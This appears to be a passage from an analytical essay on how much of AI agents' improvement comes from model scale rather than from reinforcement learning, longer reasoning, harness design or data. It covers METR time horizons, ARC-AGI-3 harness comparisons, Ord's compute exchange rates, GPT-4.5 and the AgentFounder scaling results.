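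The finding about long reasoning also has critics. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. The scatter in answers would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence lumps together agents that lose track of an earlier instruction, never look for information they need, or have bad values. To detect the first failure, it proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before a decision and checking whether the mistake disappears.

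### Averaging several attempts

Combining several attempts partly cancels out scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini answer each of a set of hard science questions 320 times, giving a probability for each option. They then averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

In the robot example, averaging four independent attempts would cut the small model's variance from 16 to 4 and its total error from 52 to 40, a 23% reduction. It would cut the large model's variance from 9 to 2.25 and its total error from 10 to 3.25, a reduction of about two thirds. If size does reduce bias faster than variance, larger models gain proportionally more from repeated attempts, and combining scale with inference compute is more useful than increasing either alone.

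Majority voting did little for Gemma 3 on the adding task, perhaps because many of the samples at a given turn shared the same mistake. Averaging also requires an agent to make several attempts before it does anything irreversible. A courier can compare four proposed routes before leaving, but can drive only one of them to deliver the parcel.

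## How much of the frontier systems' gains comes from scale

The AI systems of late 2026 make far better decisions than those of 2024, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from scale. A new model usually has newer data, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and a better harness than the last one, and often a different size. Researchers who study games or small language models can enlarge a network and keep everything else the same, but the companies that build the strongest systems have little reason to do that.

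### Longer tasks, unfamiliar games and open problems

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses progress as a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

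p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With β = 1, an agent with a horizon of 4 hours would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can keep running.

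GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's old tasks were too short to measure such agents well, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

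The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But an error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress. The early growth was also less impressive than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

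ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a pure test of decisions. It puts an agent into turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. Frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Earlier language models explored badly even when choosing among a handful of coloured buttons.

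The mathematical results of 2026 are a different kind of evidence, because nobody had written these proofs down and so the systems did not copy them from a demonstrator. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. In terms of a town's streets, the conjecture is that if no single closure would cut off any part of the town, there is a set of round trips that together use every street exactly twice. OpenAI later released the hundreds of further results already described. People still chose the problems, but a long proof involves many choices about what to try next.

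### Why the trend does not identify its cause

Suppose that with every release, a company makes its model ten times larger and uses ten times as much reinforcement learning and reasoning, and each release scores 12 points higher on some test. Size might be responsible for all 12 points, or for only 2, with 4 from reinforcement learning and 6 from reasoning. Both explanations fit every past release perfectly, so only a release that breaks the pattern can distinguish them. If the next model is ten times larger but otherwise the same, it should gain 12 points under the first explanation and 2 under the second.

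Outsiders can't plot performance against size, because the leading companies don't publish parameter counts, amounts of training data or the computation they spend on reinforcement learning. Release date is a poor substitute for size, since other factors also improve over time. The most useful evidence therefore comes from the few cases in which one factor changed and the rest stayed roughly the same.

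### The same model in a different harness

The harness's effect is the easiest to isolate. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous conjecture but did badly on ARC-AGI-3's simple-looking puzzles. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning available on later moves and one that condensed the record when it grew too long. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings. The model's parameters did not change, so scale contributed nothing to this gain.

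ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, then ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI's two settings do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
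| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter added 60 points at medium effort and 36 at maximum effort. Extra reasoning added 24 points in the standard harness and practically nothing with the adapter, where almost no points were left to gain. Neither the adapter nor extra reasoning contributes a fixed share of the score, because each makes up for a lack of the other. In the standard harness, the full test cost about $48,000 at medium effort and $26,000 at maximum effort, because the model needed fewer moves when it thought longer about each one.

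GPT-6.2 Astra likewise went from 70.3% to 100% with an adapter, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) makes clear that the perfect score depended on it. But the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It stops the model from losing what it has worked out, so one could equally say that the standard set-up hides some of the model's ability. The adapter also leaves most of the rise on the standard set-up, from under 1% to 70.3%, unexplained.

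Part of that rise may come from how the model represents a game. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) as the kind of symbolic world model he had argued for. He also complained that little is known about how the system works or how robust the ability is. Without that knowledge, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the ability to write such rules came from a larger network, rewards for winning games or something else.

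The ARC Prize competition is a reason to doubt that frontier size is necessary. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness. Its system runs offline, so it can't use the large commercial models. But Tufa Labs designed the system for this one test, while a frontier model has to do many other tasks well. Contest scores also may not be strictly comparable with those on the main leaderboard.

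### Taking the written reasoning away

Another way to isolate the model is to stop it from writing out its reasoning, known as *chain of thought* (CoT). *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured time horizons without CoT on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, meaning it could correctly answer about half of the questions that take people that long. The horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019.

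METR's horizon, which includes reasoning and a harness, doubled a little less than twice a year over most of that period and now doubles more than three times a year. The recent acceleration therefore seems to have come mostly from abilities that need written reasoning or tools. This comparison doesn't show that the network accounts for a third of the progress, because the two measures use different tasks, and a minute of trivia and a minute of debugging are not equally hard for a model. The effects of the network, reasoning and harness also multiply each other. A long chain of steps is useful only if each step is reasonably reliable, as the arithmetic of long tasks shows, so an improvement that adds seconds to the horizon without reasoning may add hours with it.

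The doubling every year is closer to an upper limit on how much scale improved models' immediate answers, because reinforcement learning and better data can improve those answers too.

### What a tenfold increase buys

In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to compare the gains from longer reasoning with those from more reinforcement learning. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%. The second gain was about half as large, so at that rate a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later charts for o3 showed a similar rate.

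To bring in pretraining, Ord used two estimates that 100 times the training computation is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Put together, the figures imply these rough exchange rates:

| Kind of computation | Increase that matches ten times the pretraining |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 times |
| Inference | about 32 times |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1,000 times |

On these figures, pretraining gives by far the largest gain per tenfold increase. Ten times the pretraining compute means roughly three times the parameters and three times the data, if it is split as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

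Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first because companies had spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord also argued that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning was indirect. In the first reasoning models, it raised scores somewhat for answers of the same length, but most of the gain came from enabling the models to make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning.

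The evidence for this comparison is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the scores come mainly from competition mathematics, and the conversion to pretraining is an educated guess. Ord expected progress from added computation to slow once reinforcement learning could no longer be scaled up cheaply, but a year later the time horizon was doubling about every 110 days, compared with about 135 days in 2025. Companies may have found better methods of reinforcement learning, or gains elsewhere may have made up for its poor returns. His figures are still a useful warning that a large gain from reinforcement learning doesn't prove it is more powerful than scale, since spending on it may simply have started from a much lower level.

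The gains are also uneven, which hints that scale does not explain all of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The largest gains are in subjects such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Scale alone would probably have produced more even gains, because a better predictor of text should improve at philosophy as well.

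This is suggestive, but judgement tasks may be harder, or need knowledge that people rarely write down. Models also fall short on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own employees do, and no model met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

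### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training

GPT-4.5 is the best public example of a frontier company increasing pretraining without adding reasoning. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model to date. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding members, put its pretraining computation at about ten times that of GPT-4. It received ordinary fine-tuning, but not the reinforcement learning that had taught o1 to reason at length. At launch, OpenAI published figures comparing it with GPT-4o, an earlier model that also lacked this reinforcement learning, and o3-mini, a small model that had received it.

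| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance software jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests and got four times as many competition mathematics problems right. This suggests that scale helps even without reinforcement learning for reasoning. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did better than GPT-4.5 on three of the tests, and by a very large margin on mathematics. On the fourth, which consisted of freelance software jobs, GPT-4.5 succeeded three times as often as o3-mini. Broad knowledge of software may matter more for those jobs than careful reasoning about one well-defined problem.

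The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of scale, because OpenAI also changed its data and fine-tuning and has not disclosed the models' sizes. GPT-4.5 also falls between GPT-4o and o3 on the capability scores quoted in the dispute over perplexity.

Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that pretraining had reached its limits. Half a year later, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, together with large increases in reinforcement learning, had not produced any very large jumps. Progress had been only slightly faster than before. This is evidence against expecting a sudden leap from larger training runs or more reinforcement learning, but it is consistent with a steady contribution from size, which is all the scaling laws predict.

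OpenAI has also not publicly made full use of GPT-4.5 as a base for further training. A larger base model may gain more from the same reinforcement learning, as larger models did in the small experiments on rewards and model size. A fair test at the frontier would compare GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 after identical reasoning training, but OpenAI has not published one.

### One recipe at three sizes

Open models allow a cleaner comparison. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba built AgentFounder, an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. One training question describes an air show only by clues, such as a museum with a pyramid in front of it, and asks which airline ordered as many aircraft as it took options to buy. The agent has to decide what to look up first, then what to do with each result.

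Su and colleagues started with Qwen3 base models and continued next-token training on about 300 billion tokens, mostly examples of agents performing tasks. Some examples paired a question with a plan and a first action, and another model filtered out plans unlikely to find the needed facts. Others took a longer search and added alternative actions at each step, so that the training data included choices instead of a single path. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on demonstrations.

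With this recipe, AgentFounder scored 20.4% at 1 billion parameters, 32.7% at 4 billion and 48.9% at 30 billion. Scores also rose steadily with more of the special training data. This training used no reward, so the results are good evidence that model size and data can improve an agent's decisions through prediction alone.

Yet the 30-billion-parameter version beat much larger models that had learned from different data. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it scored 39.9%, compared with 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Training on data that showed how to choose a search mattered more than this difference in size. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial agent of unknown size, scored 51.5%.

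Even parameter count is an ambiguous measure of scale here. The 30-billion-parameter network uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, fewer than a conventional network with 4 billion. Its advantage over the 4-billion version therefore comes from its greater storage capacity or from other differences between the two base models, not from more computation per token.

The effects of data and reinforcement learning are also hard to separate in AgentFounder. Language models wrote the plans in its training data, and some of the search results could come from the records of earlier reinforcement learning runs. When a model learns to predict the records of another model that was trained with rewards, its improvement is counted as an effect of better data. Frontier companies may do the same on a larger scale, which would lead people to overestimate the contribution of pretraining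 and underestimate that of reinforcement learning.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

The companies' accounts from 2026 don't establish how much scale contributed to the gains. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the recent, faster fall in its base models' loss came from making the models larger.

In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting the threshold requires progress in overall capability to be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, not faster growth in computing power. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

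METR examined the claim from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main finding that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration.

That leaves more room for scale than it may seem. If progress went from one unit a year to two and research by AI caused just over half of the extra unit, it accounts for just over a quarter of current progress. Larger models, reinforcement learning and human researchers account for the rest. Research by AI also works through scale and training, since an AI researcher improves a model by finding better data, a better training method or a cheaper way to train a larger network.

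*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier, without any increase in research effort. It adds that some improvements in method may work only at larger scales, so companies might stop finding them if their models stopped growing. If so, size would contribute to progress even in a year when the main improvement was a new algorithm.

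Readers can't check METR's reasoning on any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. Companies most want to protect the details that would separate the effect of size from that of other factors.

### Forecasting from size alone

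Most successful forecasts of frontier systems have extrapolated the whole trend without separating its causes, and even these have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By November the best systems had reached about a working week. Such a forecast assumes that companies will keep increasing every ingredient together, so it can't be used to predict progress in a year when they can afford larger models but not longer reasoning, or the reverse.

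A forecaster who knows only that the next model will be larger can predict less. The loss will probably fall by a predictable amount if the data and methods stay the same, although the formulas become unreliable far beyond the training runs they were fitted to. Scores may also be predictable if the training recipe stays the same. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters, AgentFounder gained about 6 points for each doubling in size. Extending that trend to 30 billion gives 50.6%, less than 2 points above the actual score of 48.9%.

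The same line fails when the training recipe changes. At about 6 points per doubling of model size, DeepSeek-V3.1 should be more than 25 points ahead of the 30-billion-parameter AgentFounder, but on BrowseComp it was 10 points behind.
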